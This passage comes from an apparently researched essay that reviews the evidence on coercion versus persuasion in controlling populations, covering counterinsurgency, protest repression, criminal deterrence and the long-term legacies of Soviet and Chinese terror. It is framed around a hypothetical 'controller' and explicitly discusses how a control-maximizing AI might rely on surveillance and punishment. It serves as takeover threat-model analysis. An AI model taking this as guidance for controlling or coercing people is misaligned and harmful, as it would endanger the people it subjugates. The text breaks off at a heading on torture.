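Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, agrees that writers have exaggerated the role of good government in Malaya, but disputes Hazelton's claims that there were no reforms and that the rebels had effectively lost by 1949. Fitzsimmons's larger objection is that almost everything favoured the British. The rebels were isolated and had no foreign support. Malaya's ethnic groups reached political agreements, independence was coming, and the Korean War raised demand for Malayan tin and rubber during the worst years of the fighting. With so many possible causes, nobody can say how much the camps contributed.

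Fitzsimmons also describes a case where a reward may have worked well. In 1970 South Vietnam began compensating landlords and giving their farmland to the tenants who worked it, including those who had sympathized with the Vietcong. A former Communist Party member told the political scientist Jeffrey Race that three changes made it much harder for the rebels to find food, information and recruits: the land reform, new local political institutions and larger local militias. This victory therefore also has several possible causes.

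Whether coercion worked in El Salvador depends on how success is defined. The government's forces tortured and murdered opponents, destroyed villages and killed peasants in areas that supported the rebels. The United States spent more than $4 billion over twelve years to help the government. The army never defeated the rebels, and the war ended in 1992 with a peace agreement that brought political reforms. Hazelton counts this as a success because the government stayed in power, but it would be a failure if success meant destroying the rebels.

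### The Boer War

Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, uses a single case, Britain's war with the Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902, to examine when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. The Boers, mostly descendants of Dutch settlers, lost their main towns but fought on in mounted bands that got food and information from the farms. The British burned the farms, drove off the livestock and put the families in concentration camps. Nearly 28,000 Boers died in the camps, most of them children, and many thousands of Black Africans died in separate ones. The Boer leaders surrendered in May 1902.

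Downes concludes that such violence can succeed when the rebels have few civilian supporters, the territory is small and no supplies arrive from outside. These conditions resemble Kalyvas's exception for people who have nowhere else to turn. They also make it possible to lock up a large part of the population, which few governments could do in a country of 50 million.

Downes chose the case because the method seemed to have worked, so it shows that indiscriminate violence can help win a war, but not how often it does. After winning the war, the British kept the peace partly by handing much of the country back to the Boers. The peace terms included money to rebuild the farms and a promise of eventual self-government. By 1910 Louis Botha, one of the Boer generals who had surrendered, was prime minister of a united South Africa within the British Empire.

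In *How Israel's War in Gaza (Partially) Rehabilitated Counterinsurgency Theory*, Cohen (2026) argues that Israel tried to avoid a hearts-and-minds strategy in Gaza and ended up showing why one matters.

### Police files from Guatemala

Comparing whole wars hides differences in what governments repress. *Undermining Resistance* (2016), by the political scientist Christopher Sullivan, examines these differences using confidential records from Guatemala's National Police, who watched, arrested and "disappeared" suspected opponents during the country's long civil war. Investigators discovered the huge police archive in 2005.

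Sullivan distinguishes dissident organizing, such as recruiting members and holding secret meetings, from open challenges, such as demonstrations and armed attacks. Fewer open challenges followed when the authorities repressed organizing, but more followed when they repressed open challenges. Police who raid a planning meeting might therefore prevent a march, while police who attack the march would probably face another.

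If this is right, studies that count only repression of visible protest will overestimate backlash, because they leave out the kind of repression that works best. But the police may have found it easier to infiltrate groups that were already weak, and Sullivan's evidence comes from one country whose security forces were willing to kill the people they identified. The result fits preventive repression better than terror, because a raid that removes an organization's leaders and membership list can break it up without frightening anyone.

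### When the opposition is unarmed

Most of the evidence so far concerns armed rebels, but a controller would also have to deal with strikes and marches. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had clearly helped bring the result about. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

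Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that many more people will join a campaign that doesn't ask them to kill. A large crowd also includes people soldiers and police know. In Belgrade in October 2000, police ignored orders to fire on the crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave office, and one officer later explained that he knew his children would be there. A government with machine police wouldn't have this problem, so this success rate may be a poor guide to what protesters could achieve against such a government.

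The comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns also has a selection problem. People may take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. If so, the violent campaigns would have failed more often whatever methods they used. Small protests that the police broke up at once are also largely missing from the data, which makes nonviolent resistance look more successful than it is.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent after 2010. One possible reason is that governments have learned to avoid massacres that turn soldiers and foreign allies against them, and instead use surveillance, propaganda and selective arrests. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements. Their crowds have become smaller relative to the population. They rely heavily on marches,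 which do less economic damage than strikes. Social media lets them gather quickly without building an organization that can plan or negotiate. More of them also have a violent fringe, which scares off other supporters.

Violent campaigns did even worse after 2010, with only 8 percent succeeding. Smaller marches can't explain that, so governments may have become better at resisting challenges of every kind. Another possibility is that campaigns became easier to start, so more weak ones began. More new nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade in the data. If many of the extra ones had little chance of succeeding, the success rate would have fallen even if repression had not become more effective.

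### Rebellions that never start

Every study in this section begins with an observable challenge. Ritter and Conrad's point that some groups stay home because they expect a crackdown therefore applies to wars as well as protests.

Suppose two rulers each have ten groups that might rebel. The first is so feared that eight of them never try. The two that do are the most determined, and both win. The second ruler is milder, so all ten groups rebel and five of them win. A researcher who compares rebellions will record that the feared ruler lost every time and the milder one lost only half the time. But the feared ruler faced two successful rebellions and the milder one faced five. (These numbers are invented.)

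We can also imagine a case that misleads in the other direction. If the feared ruler's cruelty had created eight new rebel groups and the army had defeated them all, a researcher would record eight victories for repression, even though none of those groups would have existed without the cruelty. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many groups would have rebelled under a different policy, which even a perfect list of wars doesn't include.

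Payment and persuasion may also prevent rebellions that researchers never count, for example when a ruler raises wages before a strike or gives a resentful region its own parliament. Anticipation therefore hides the best results of every method from these studies, not just those of coercion. This makes it especially hard to learn from wars whether coercion works better than the alternatives.

Researchers have also studied security and victory more than willing cooperation. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Lessons of 20 Years of Counterinsurgency Research* reports that fewer than 10 percent of the works in its review examined how particular strategies affected popular support for the government, and only 1.3 percent examined whether reforms of state institutions succeeded. This research therefore offers little guidance on which methods would lead people to pay taxes and report crimes without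 supervision.

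## Surveys, field experiments and policing data on fear and anger

Studies of wars and protest movements record what people did after a government hurt or threatened them, but rarely why. The same beating can frighten one witness and enrage another. To find out how these feelings affect dissent, researchers have made volunteers feel afraid, interviewed the same people before and after a crackdown, and tracked protests day by day as police used different tactics.

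### Frightening people in Zimbabwe

Young (2018), in *The Psychology of State Repression*, ran an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, whose government had a long record of violence against its opponents. Young randomly assigned them either to recall and describe things that frightened them, which was meant to make them mildly afraid, or to do a neutral exercise. The fear exercise greatly reduced both how willing people said they were to dissent and how much they dissented when they had a real chance to do so.

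The exercise changed people's feelings but not their actual risk of punishment, and p, q and F in the rule for obedience were the same for both groups. But the frightened people were more pessimistic about the things a person weighs before dissenting, and less willing to take risks. A government that keeps people afraid may therefore get more obedience than its punishments alone would produce.

Aldama, Sambrano and colleagues, including Young, add that fear can make people doubt that anyone else will join. Protesters are usually safer in a large crowd, so this doubt can keep people at home who would all have marched if they had expected each other to come.

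Real repression can provoke dissent as well as fear, however. For *Repression and dissent in moments of uncertainty*, LeBas repeatedly interviewed the same Zimbabweans in the months around the 2018 election, when they saw both protests and a violent response. Exposure to repression made people more willing to dissent, and so did exposure to other people's dissent.

The two results are compatible because Young isolated the effect of fear, while LeBas measured the combined effect of everything that comes with real violence, including anger and news about what the government is willing to do. The election may also have given people hope that dissent could change something. But nobody assigned the 2018 violence at random, and people who say they will protest don't always do it.

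### Who becomes afraid

*Police Repression and Protest Behavior* used daily school attendance records to study how students in Chile responded after a stray police bullet killed a student during a large protest. It followed the victim's schoolmates and students who lived near the shooting, over hundreds of days with and without protests. It found that the killing temporarily deterred students with social links to the victim from protesting, but that living near the shooting made no difference.

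The killing also made students more likely to join a student-led boycott two years later, an effect that a study counting only marches would have missed. A boycott doesn't require anyone to face armed police, so some students may have stayed angry but chosen a safer kind of protest out of fear.

People in the same organization can also react in opposite ways. *The Rebel Alliance Strikes Back* followed individual members of the Republic of New Africa, the Black nationalist group whose decline Davenport and Loyle traced. After repression, some members took part more and others dropped out, while the organization as a whole mounted more challenges to the authorities. If 60 of 100 members quit and the other 40 each do three times as much, the group's activity rises by a fifth even though the police have frightened most of its members. (These figures are invented.)

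### Television in Moldova

People who weren't at a protest can only be angry about police violence if they hear about it, and their reaction depends on who tells them. In April 2009, Moldovans protested against the ruling Communist Party's election victory, and the police cracked down hard. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Protests out of control* reports that private television stations lost power and mobile phones stopped working around the protest. That evening, President Vladimir Voronin appeared on public television and called the protests an attempted coup.

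*Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* (Pop-Eleches and Way, 2021) uses survey interviews with the same Moldovans before and after the crackdown, along with maps of where the repression took place and where people could watch independent television. Where people could watch it, repression led them to reject the government's account and support opposition candidates, and made them slightly more willing to protest. Where they couldn't, repression made them more likely to accept the government's account and vote for the ruling party, and less willing to protest.

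The survey followed the same people over time, so the result doesn't come from comparing different sets of respondents. But access to independent channels wasn't random, and places without them may have differed in other ways that affected how people reacted. Pop-Eleches and Way found a similar pattern in surveys from 134 countries between 2004 and 2016, which makes it less likely that Moldova was a special case.

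Where repression helped the government, threats were probably only part of the reason. Fear could explain why people became less willing to protest, but it doesn't easily explain why they accepted the government's story, which looks more like persuasion. Despite the partial blackout, the Communists were in opposition a year later.

*Propaganda and Repression in Diverse Societies* (2025) models how the two methods support each other. In the model, persuasion works better when the regime's opponents face harsher repression, and a regime that can single out its less supportive citizens for repression manipulates everyone else more intensively. The model also implies that regimes in diverse societies have to rely more on repression, because propaganda works less well there. Talgatova (2024), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, similarly argues that researchers should study censorship, propaganda,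 surveillance and repression as one system. If both papers are right, asking whether coercion beats persuasion can be misleading, because each may work better alongside the other.

Censorship also affects what researchers can see. According to *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), observed repression can fall while total repression rises. Suppose the police beat 50 people in public one year, then beat 200 the next year but hide 180 of the beatings. A researcher would see beatings fall from 50 to 20 and, if protest fell too, might conclude that gentler policing had calmed people down. A ruler who hides violence to avoid backlash also loses some deterrence, because beatings can't frighten people who never learn of them.

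### Four police tactics in Chile

In October 2019, a rise in public transport fares in Santiago set off protests across Chile that lasted until the pandemic. *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro 2024) compared four police tactics in 346 municipalities over 74 days. The protest data came from press reports, and the repression data came from legal complaints against police and soldiers. The table shows how protest changed as each tactic became more frequent.

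| Tactic | Incidents recorded | Incidents the day before | Incidents over three days | Incidents over seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bullets | 1,191 | Little change | Less protest | Less protest |
| Beatings | 750 | More protest | No clear change | Less protest |
| Arrests | 258 | Slightly more protest | More protest | More protest, but a weaker link |
| Tear gas and water cannon | 106 | No clear change | No clear change | More protest |

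Beatings were associated with more protest the next day but less when they continued for a week. Arrests were associated with more protest over all three periods. Castro classifies the tactics by how much physical harm they do and whether police target particular people. After a week, the two most harmful tactics, rubber bullets and beatings, were associated with less protest, and the two milder ones with more. Targeting seemed to matter less than harm, since police beat particular people but fire rubber bullets more widely.

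This pattern is some evidence against the view that accurate punishment works better than harsh punishment. But there is only one tactic for each of the four combinations of harm and aim, so any other difference between the tactics could explain the pattern. Police also choose their tactics according to what protesters are doing, and Castro presents the results as correlations.

Chile's National Institute of Human Rights counted 10,253 arrests by mid-January 2020, according to CIVICUS Monitor, while Castro's data contain 258, all of which led to a legal complaint. Castro's cases therefore probably involved more abuse, or people more willing to challenge the police, than ordinary arrests did.

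Protest was also fading over the period, from about 87 events a day in late October to about 10 a day in December by Castro's counts. In mid-November, Chile's main parties agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution, which may have persuaded some people to stop marching. The statistical model accounts for recent protest, but it doesn't separate the effect of police violence from that of the agreement.

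Force that hurts nobody may sometimes work better than violence. Castro cites research by Dornschneider-Elkink and Edmonds (2024), who suggest that street blockades and curfews can reduce dissent more than violent repression does. A blockade can physically stop a march even if nobody fears injury.

### What researchers count as backlash

These studies don't all measure the same thing, since a government can lose support without facing more protest. Castro counts protests, Pop-Eleches and Way measure opinions and votes, and LeBas measures intentions. Ritter and colleagues reviewed 91 articles and found that researchers use "backlash" for anything from a fall in a president's approval rating to terrorism. Of those articles, 58 cover protest and violence and 33 cover public opinion. Among the 33, 19 found that repression reduced support for the government, and 14 found that support held steady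 or rose.

Ritter and colleagues also sort the explanations for backlash into three groups. Repression may make people angry, it may make it easier for activists to organize (for example, if prisoners build new networks in jail), or it may teach people something about the government. They found that most researchers assume one of these explanations without testing it. For example, a researcher may see approval fall after a shooting and write that the public was outraged without having measured outrage.

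In a slide presentation of their own model, Ritter and colleagues define backlash more narrowly. A bystander joins a demonstration if the personal cost of joining is below some limit, and backlash is a rise in that limit caused by earlier repression. Anger alone isn't enough to raise it. Suppose that seeing a beating makes a man feel worse by 10 units. If marching would relieve 4 of them, he will accept 4 more units of risk to march. If marching would relieve none, he feels just as bad on the street as at home, and his anger gives him no reason to go. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

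A ruler could therefore prevent backlash by making protest seem pointless, even if people stay just as angry. Fear may have worked partly this way in Young's experiment, since it made people more pessimistic.

A large protest after a crackdown doesn't show which explanation is right. In the model, angry bystanders make activists work harder, and that work brings out more bystanders, so both explanations predict a large protest.

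### Quiet that ends suddenly

A person who hides an opinion out of fear still has it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, including the threat of punishment. He used the idea in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, and developed it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

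Kuran assumes that each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already openly oppose the government before that person will too. In his example of ten people, the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, which makes 10 percent, but nobody else joins because the next two people need 20 percent.

Now suppose one of those two people has a bad encounter with an official, and that person's threshold falls from 20 to 10. That person joins, bringing the total to 20 percent. The next person then joins, making it 30 percent, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Just before the encounter, an observer would have seen one protester and nine quiet people in both societies.

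The example shows why a government can find it hard to know how safe it is, a problem related to the dictator's dilemma. It also shows how the same act of repression can have no visible effect in one place and start a revolution in another. Kuran reports that when pollsters asked East Germans after their revolution whether they had expected it a year earlier, only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

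The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe the thresholds before a revolution, and afterwards people may falsely claim that they always opposed the old government. Kuran's argument also doesn't imply that every quiet dictatorship is about to fall. If the second-lowest threshold is 50 instead of 20, one bad encounter with an official won't start a revolution.

Researchers can still estimate how many people hide their views. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of, say, three politicians and report how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the country's leader added. If the second group's average is 0.8 higher, about 80 percent support the leader, but no individual has revealed an opinion.

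Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within ten points of the result from direct questions. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found a much larger gap in China, where more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent.

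Guriev and Treisman would expect the Russian result from a ruler who relies on his reputation. The Chinese result suggests that fear hides much opposition, although at least half the respondents still seemed to support the party. Both estimates are inexact because people tend to report slightly fewer items when a list is longer, which can make a leader look less popular than he is, and because some people may not trust even this method to protect them.

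### Certainty and severity

Criminologists who study punishment have much better data than researchers who study dissent, because police forces and courts record millions of cases and governments often change the law for everyone at once. Criminologists ask whether people respond more to the certainty of being caught or to the severity of the punishment.

Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concludes that the certainty of punishment, and in particular of being caught, deters crime more than the severity of punishment does. Nagin found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters much crime. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's review *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) similarly found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it falls when punishments become harsher.

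One of the best tests of whether heavier sentences deter crime comes from Florida, where courts generally treated people as juveniles until they turned 18 and as adults from then on, with much heavier sentences. In *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* (2005), David Lee and McCrary compared offending just before and just after the eighteenth birthday. Serious offending fell by only about 2 percent, not the sharp drop expected if young people had responded strongly to the heavier sentences.

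Impatience could explain this. Suppose a man cares half as much about each year in prison as about the year before it. If the first year counts as 1, a ten-year sentence counts as about 1.998 and a twenty-year sentence as about 2. Doubling the sentence adds almost nothing to the punishment he expects, while doubling his chance of being caught doubles it. These numbers are invented, and few people are this impatient. People may also not know what the sentences are, or much of the harm may come from the arrest itself, if they lose a job or their family's respect.

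More police can also reduce crime without catching anyone. A burglar who sees an officer outside a shop may leave. Nagin considers this an important part of how police deter crime.

Even certain punishment doesn't always reduce crime. In a Hawaii programme called HOPE, judges quickly and reliably imposed short jail stays when people on probation broke the rules. An early trial under one judge found that participants were 55 percent less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. But when researchers repeated the trial in four other places, the programme did not reduce reoffending overall.

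These studies are also mostly limited to comparing prison sentences of different lengths, so we can't infer from them how people would respond to torture or to the murder of their families. Even for the death penalty, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing studies didn't show whether it deterred murder more than prison did.

Within that range, though, the evidence goes against Miller's picture of efficient cruelty. A controller choosing between catching more offenders and hurting them more would usually do better to catch more, though this would still be coercion. The finding on jobs suggests that offering people something better to do can also work, but Chalfin and McCrary don't show that a dollar spent on jobs prevents more crime than a dollar spent on police.

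### From crime to dissent

Some of this should carry over to dissent. Protesters, like burglars, can be impatient or misinformed about punishments. A government also has to identify its opponents before it can punish them reliably, which is the central problem in Kalyvas's theory of civil war. But dissent differs from ordinary crime in several ways that affect how well deterrence works.

A protester's chance of punishment depends on how many others take part, which isn't usually true of a burglar's. If the police can arrest 100 people, each person in a crowd of 500 has a 20 percent chance of arrest, but each person in a crowd of 50,000 has a 0.2 percent chance. A government therefore finds it hardest to make punishment certain when it faces the most opposition, unless it can identify people in a crowd and arrest them later.

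Castro cites police figures of almost five million people at protests in Chile between October and December 2019. There were 10,253 arrests, or about one for every 500 participants. The police may have counted regular protesters many times, in which case each regular's risk of arrest over the whole period was higher. Even so, most people could expect to go home after a protest, so Castro's results don't show what would have happened if arrest had been nearly certain.

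A successful theft leaves the courts in place, but protesters who bring down a government may escape prosecution, and the officials who ordered the arrests may face it instead. Fear can therefore collapse quickly once people think the government might fall, much as in Kuran's example.

Punishing a protester can also turn other people against the government, which punishing a burglar usually doesn't do because most people agree that burglary is wrong. If many people sympathize with the protesters, more reliable arrests will make those people angrier. The evidence from Moldova suggests that a government can limit this anger by controlling the news, which Florida's courts didn't have to do to jail thieves.

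Finally, some dissidents want the police to arrest them. People who sit down in a road to draw attention to an unjust law may hope for a trial and newspaper photographs, so a higher chance of arrest can make protest more attractive to them, at least while the punishment is mild. Harsher punishment might deter some of them even if more certain punishment would not, whereas research on ordinary crime suggests that certainty deters more than severity.

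## Effects of repression decades later

Fear may keep people away from next week's march, but a controller usually needs them to obey for years. Zhukov expects resistance to return once the threats stop, whereas Kalyvas expects some obedience to outlast them. Researchers have looked for evidence by tracking places and families over the decades after rulers such as Stalin and Mao terrorized them.

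### Stalin's famine in Ukraine

Between 1932 and 1934, more than three million people, about a tenth of the population, starved to death in Soviet Ukraine. After a poor harvest, officials treated villages that missed their grain quotas as saboteurs. They confiscated food and seeds, barred the villages from buying more, and stopped people from leaving to look for food. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the deaths, but survivors generally blamed the government.

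*Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) compares later political behaviour across 386 districts with higher and lower death rates. The worst-hit districts might already have been more hostile to Moscow, so the study uses the weather as a source of chance variation. Unusual heat, cold or rain in 1931 and 1932 damaged the harvest more in some districts than in others, and officials then punished the worse-affected districts for the shortage.

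In a 2017 survey, people in districts where the weather had been worse were more likely to call the famine genocide and less likely to attribute it to crop failure, though we might expect them to blame the weather for these extra deaths.

The table shows how doubling a district's famine death rate changed its later opposition to Moscow. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Years | Measure of opposition | Moscow's ability to punish it | Effect |
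|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Scarcity of pro-Soviet partisan camps | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Votes against the only Soviet candidate | Strong | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties | Weak | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests under a pro-Russian president | Weak | +0.50 |

Germany occupied Ukraine for much of the first period, and partisans fighting the Germans needed food and shelter from villagers. The partisans had fewer camps in districts where the famine had been worse. One woman recalled that people welcomed the Germans because "they were going to save us from the Communists". After the war, the same districts cast fewer votes against Soviet candidates, in elections where ballots were rarely secret.

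The protest results are the least certain. A simple comparison shows almost no link between famine deaths and protest in either period, so these results depend heavily on the weather method.

### When the threat came and went

Voting differs from protesting or feeding guerrillas, so the table alone can't show that the threat made the difference. Rozenas and Zhukov therefore also looked for changes within each period. In 1941, partisans had the most trouble in famine districts. The gap narrowed until 1943, and by 1944 they were meeting less opposition there than elsewhere. In between, the Red Army had won at Stalingrad and Kursk, and villagers could see that the Soviet secret police were coming back. (The front was also moving across Ukraine, which may have affected where partisans camped.)

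The link between famine and protest also changed over time. It was strongest in the winter of 1989–90, when the share of protests across the Soviet Union that ended in arrests fell from 14 percent in August to 2 percent in January. It weakened in late 1990, as that share rose from 1 percent to 9 percent.

The 2017 survey covered 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists had held some towns for up to 90 days. In towns the separatists had never held, people who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups than others were, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared in towns the separatists had held for 90 days.

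We can describe this pattern with the rule that a person obeys if the threat, (p − q)F, is greater than b, the value of resisting. To use invented numbers, suppose resisting is worth 2 to a farmer, so any threat above 2 keeps him obedient. A massacre in his village makes him want revenge, which raises b to 4, but it also convinces him that the government is ruthless, so he now sees a threat of 6. He obeys and seems more loyal than before. If the police later weaken and the threat falls to 3, he rebels, while a farmer from an untouched village still obeys. After the massacre, the ruler has to keep the threat above 4 in the first farmer's village, instead of above 2.

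One of Rozenas and Zhukov's results doesn't fit this account well. They examined the records of more than a million Red Army soldiers born in Soviet Ukraine. Soldiers could be executed for deserting, so those from famine districts should have been especially obedient. Instead, they were more likely to desert, defect, go missing or become prisoners, and less likely to be killed or wounded in battle. Both estimates fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, and becoming a prisoner is a poor sign of disloyalty.

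*Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2023) used more than 100 million Red Army records and found nearly the opposite. Soldiers from places with more repression before the war were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they received fewer medals for personal bravery. Perhaps arrests and starvation affect people differently. If *Fighting for Tyranny* is right, terror made soldiers more obedient but less willing to go beyond their orders.

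### Deportations from western Ukraine

When the Red Army retook western Ukraine in 1944, nationalist rebels kept fighting. The Soviet police often couldn't tell who was helping the rebels, so they deported more than 250,000 people, including whole families and sometimes entire villages. Rebel attacks fell by 38.9 percent in the average district immediately after deportations, but rose by 7 percent after conventional operations. As with the Baltic deportations, much of this success probably came from brute force.

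*The Political Legacy of Violence* (Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov, 2017) examines how 226 of these districts voted between 2004 and 2014. The police had concentrated on suspected rebel strongholds, which might have voted against pro-Russian parties anyway. To account for this, the paper uses differences in deportation that came from access to railways. The police could deport people more easily from places near a line, and earlier governments had built most of the lines. The paper estimates that 289 more deportees in a district (one standard deviation) cut the pro-Russian parties' margin in the 2012 election by about 6 percentage points. The estimates were negative in all seven elections but statistically unclear in two.

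Rozenas and colleagues also compared polling stations on either side of old district borders, because some local officials had been much more zealous than others. Officials deported 810 people from Horodok district, for example, but only 116 from neighbouring Yavoriv. In this comparison, too, support for pro-Russian parties was 0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations lower where there had been more deportations.

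The railway estimates need some caution because a typical difference in distance from a railway changed the number of deportees by only about 31. The estimate for 289 deportees scales up the effect of that small difference roughly ninefold, so the border comparison is important supporting evidence. Together, the results suggest that the deportations helped to end a rebellion but left hostility that was still affecting elections sixty years later.

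### Memory in families and neighbourhoods

In May 1944, the Soviet authorities deported the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority, to Central Asia. Between 20 and 46 percent of them died on the journey or in the first year. For *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, Lupu and Peisakhin (2017) interviewed 300 survivors, 600 of their children and 1,004 of their grandchildren in late 2014.

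Moscow had deported all Crimean Tatars, loyal or not, so Lupu and Peisakhin could compare families that lost more relatives with families that lost fewer. With each additional death, grandchildren tended to identify more strongly as Crimean Tatars and as victims, and were more likely to see Russia as a threat. They were also more likely to vote, and they used their votes to oppose Russia's ruling party and its annexation of Crimea. The comparison is imperfect because poorer families may have lost more people, and families that resent Russia more may remember more of their dead.

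The survey took place after Russia had annexed Crimea, when the threat from Moscow was not weak. Yet the descendants of the worst-hit families were more willing to oppose Moscow, at least in how they voted and what they told interviewers. This is evidence against a simple rule that past victims obey whenever the threat returns, although voting is usually safer than protesting.

Memories of the famine may survive through neighbours and friends as well as families. In the 2017 survey in eastern Ukraine, only about 20 percent of people said they had lost relatives in the famine, but people from the worst-hit areas were more anti-Russian whether or not their own relatives had died.

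### When the regime survives

The Soviet Union collapsed, but the Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power since the Cultural Revolution, a decade of political violence that Mao began in 1966. Wang (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Violence During China's Cultural Revolution*, matched local death rates from 1966 to 1971 with a national survey from 2008. Among people who had grown up in the same area, one more death per 1,000 residents was associated with about a quarter of a point less trust in national leaders, on a four-point scale. It was also associated with rating China's lack of democracy as 1.1 points more serious, on a scale from 0 to 10.

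But they were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have joined a protest. Wang calls such people "silent dissidents" because they resent the regime but don't act against it. The evidence that they resent the regime is stronger than the evidence that they protest less. Only about 1 percent of the 1,461 people in the protest analysis, roughly 14 people, said they had protested, and Wang acknowledges that frightened people may have hidden their protests from the interviewer.

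The size of all these effects also depends on the statistical model. They were several times smaller before Wang adjusted for differences between areas and people, and the adjusted figures come from only 43 prefectures. But Wang got similar results using distance from sulphur mines. Arms factories needed sulphur for gunpowder, and the soldiers who guarded the factories kept the surrounding area calmer.

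People who had moved to a violent area as adults showed little effect, which suggests that the violence didn't work mainly by damaging local government. Younger people who often discussed politics with their families were more affected than those who didn't, even though the government censors public discussion of the period.

María Angélica Bautista and colleagues found in *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy* (2023) that Augusto Pinochet's regime in Chile killed more people in counties near military bases. In the 1988 referendum on whether Pinochet should stay in power, people in those counties were more likely to register and to vote against him. But elections after the return to democracy showed no lasting change in political preferences, so the political effects of repression don't always last for generations.

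### Withdrawal and mistrust

Some people respond to repression by withdrawing from politics. *Stalin's Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression* (Zhukov and Talibova, 2016) matched millions of Soviet arrest records with voting in Russia between 2003 and 2012. Turnout was lower in places that had suffered more repression under Stalin. The published version reports a similar pattern in Ukraine, where fear of the government in office is a less likely explanation. Mistrust of politics could explain the pattern, or perhaps the loss of people who would have organized their neighbours.

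However, the loss of organizers can't easily explain why the famine districts resisted the partisans in 1941 but not in 1944, because the famine's victims were already dead by 1941. How people first reacted to repression may also matter, and *Legacy of Resisting State Repression* (2025), about the Gwangju uprising in South Korea, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this.

Less violent control can also leave mistrust behind. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) found that after German reunification, people trusted each other and institutions less in places where the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more informers. Those places also had lower incomes and more unemployment. A controller that needs productive workers could therefore harm its own interests by watching people, even if it rarely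 hurt them.

In Taiwan, generations who experienced government violence in 1947, directly or indirectly, were less likely to support the former ruling party in surveys between 1990 and 2017, according to *The Long-Term Effects of State Repression on Political Behavior and Attitudes* (2021). *The Long-Term Impact of Mobilization and Repression on Political Trust* compares graduates who started college just before a major student protest with those who started after its suppression. More than 25 years later, those who were in college during the protest trusted the government less. The two groups were close in age, so they probably differed little beforehand, but the protest itself may have changed the first group as much as the crackdown did.

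The broadest review, *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), reanalysed data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. Exposure to wartime violence made people more hostile to their former enemies by 0.07 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. It also made them more likely to vote for their own group's parties, but had no average effect on whether they voted.

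Barceló found little sign that the hostility fades, although only about a quarter of the studies measured effects more than 20 years later. The review excludes repression outside wars, so we can't use it to judge whether the effects of Stalin's famine or the Cultural Revolution were typical. Much of the evidence on long-term effects of repression comes from the former Soviet Union, and Zhukov co-wrote several of the main studies.

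### The running cost of fear

On the whole, the evidence favours Zhukov's prediction over Kalyvas's. Terror sometimes produced obedience for decades, but these studies give little sign that it made people loyal. Kalyvas could reply that he expects loyalty to come from long control, with its jobs and protection, rather than from violence. These studies don't test that claim, because they mostly compare places under the same government.

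If obedience depends on the threat, a ruler has to keep paying for police, informers and soldiers, but this may not cost much. Most of the Soviet violence after the war took place outside the famine districts, but those districts still voted as Moscow wanted. People there already knew what the government could do, so it didn't need to keep using violence to remind them.

Repression may do a regime more harm when something interrupts the threat of punishment, as the German invasion did in 1941. A control-maximizing AI would face a similar danger if a rival attacked it or its surveillance failed, because the people it had treated worst might be the first to help its enemies. This danger would matter much less if the AI could be sure of never losing its power to punish, as in stable totalitarianism.

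Rulers may also choose terror because they won't be around for the consequences. In lecture slides on Russian security policy, Zhukov raises the possibility that Soviet leaders chose repression because they gave the future less weight. In 1933, a ruler who valued each year 5 percent less than the one before would have given a loss in 1989 about 6 percent of its full weight.

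## What records of torture show about extracting information

A population too frightened to speak is no use to a controller who wants information from it. In *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, Miller writes that Hernán Cortés used "strategic torture" on the Aztecs because it was the most effective way to secure resources and win. The best-known victim, whom Miller does not name, is Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor. The Spaniards tortured him in 1521 to find out where he had hidden his gold.

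### Cuauhtémoc's gold

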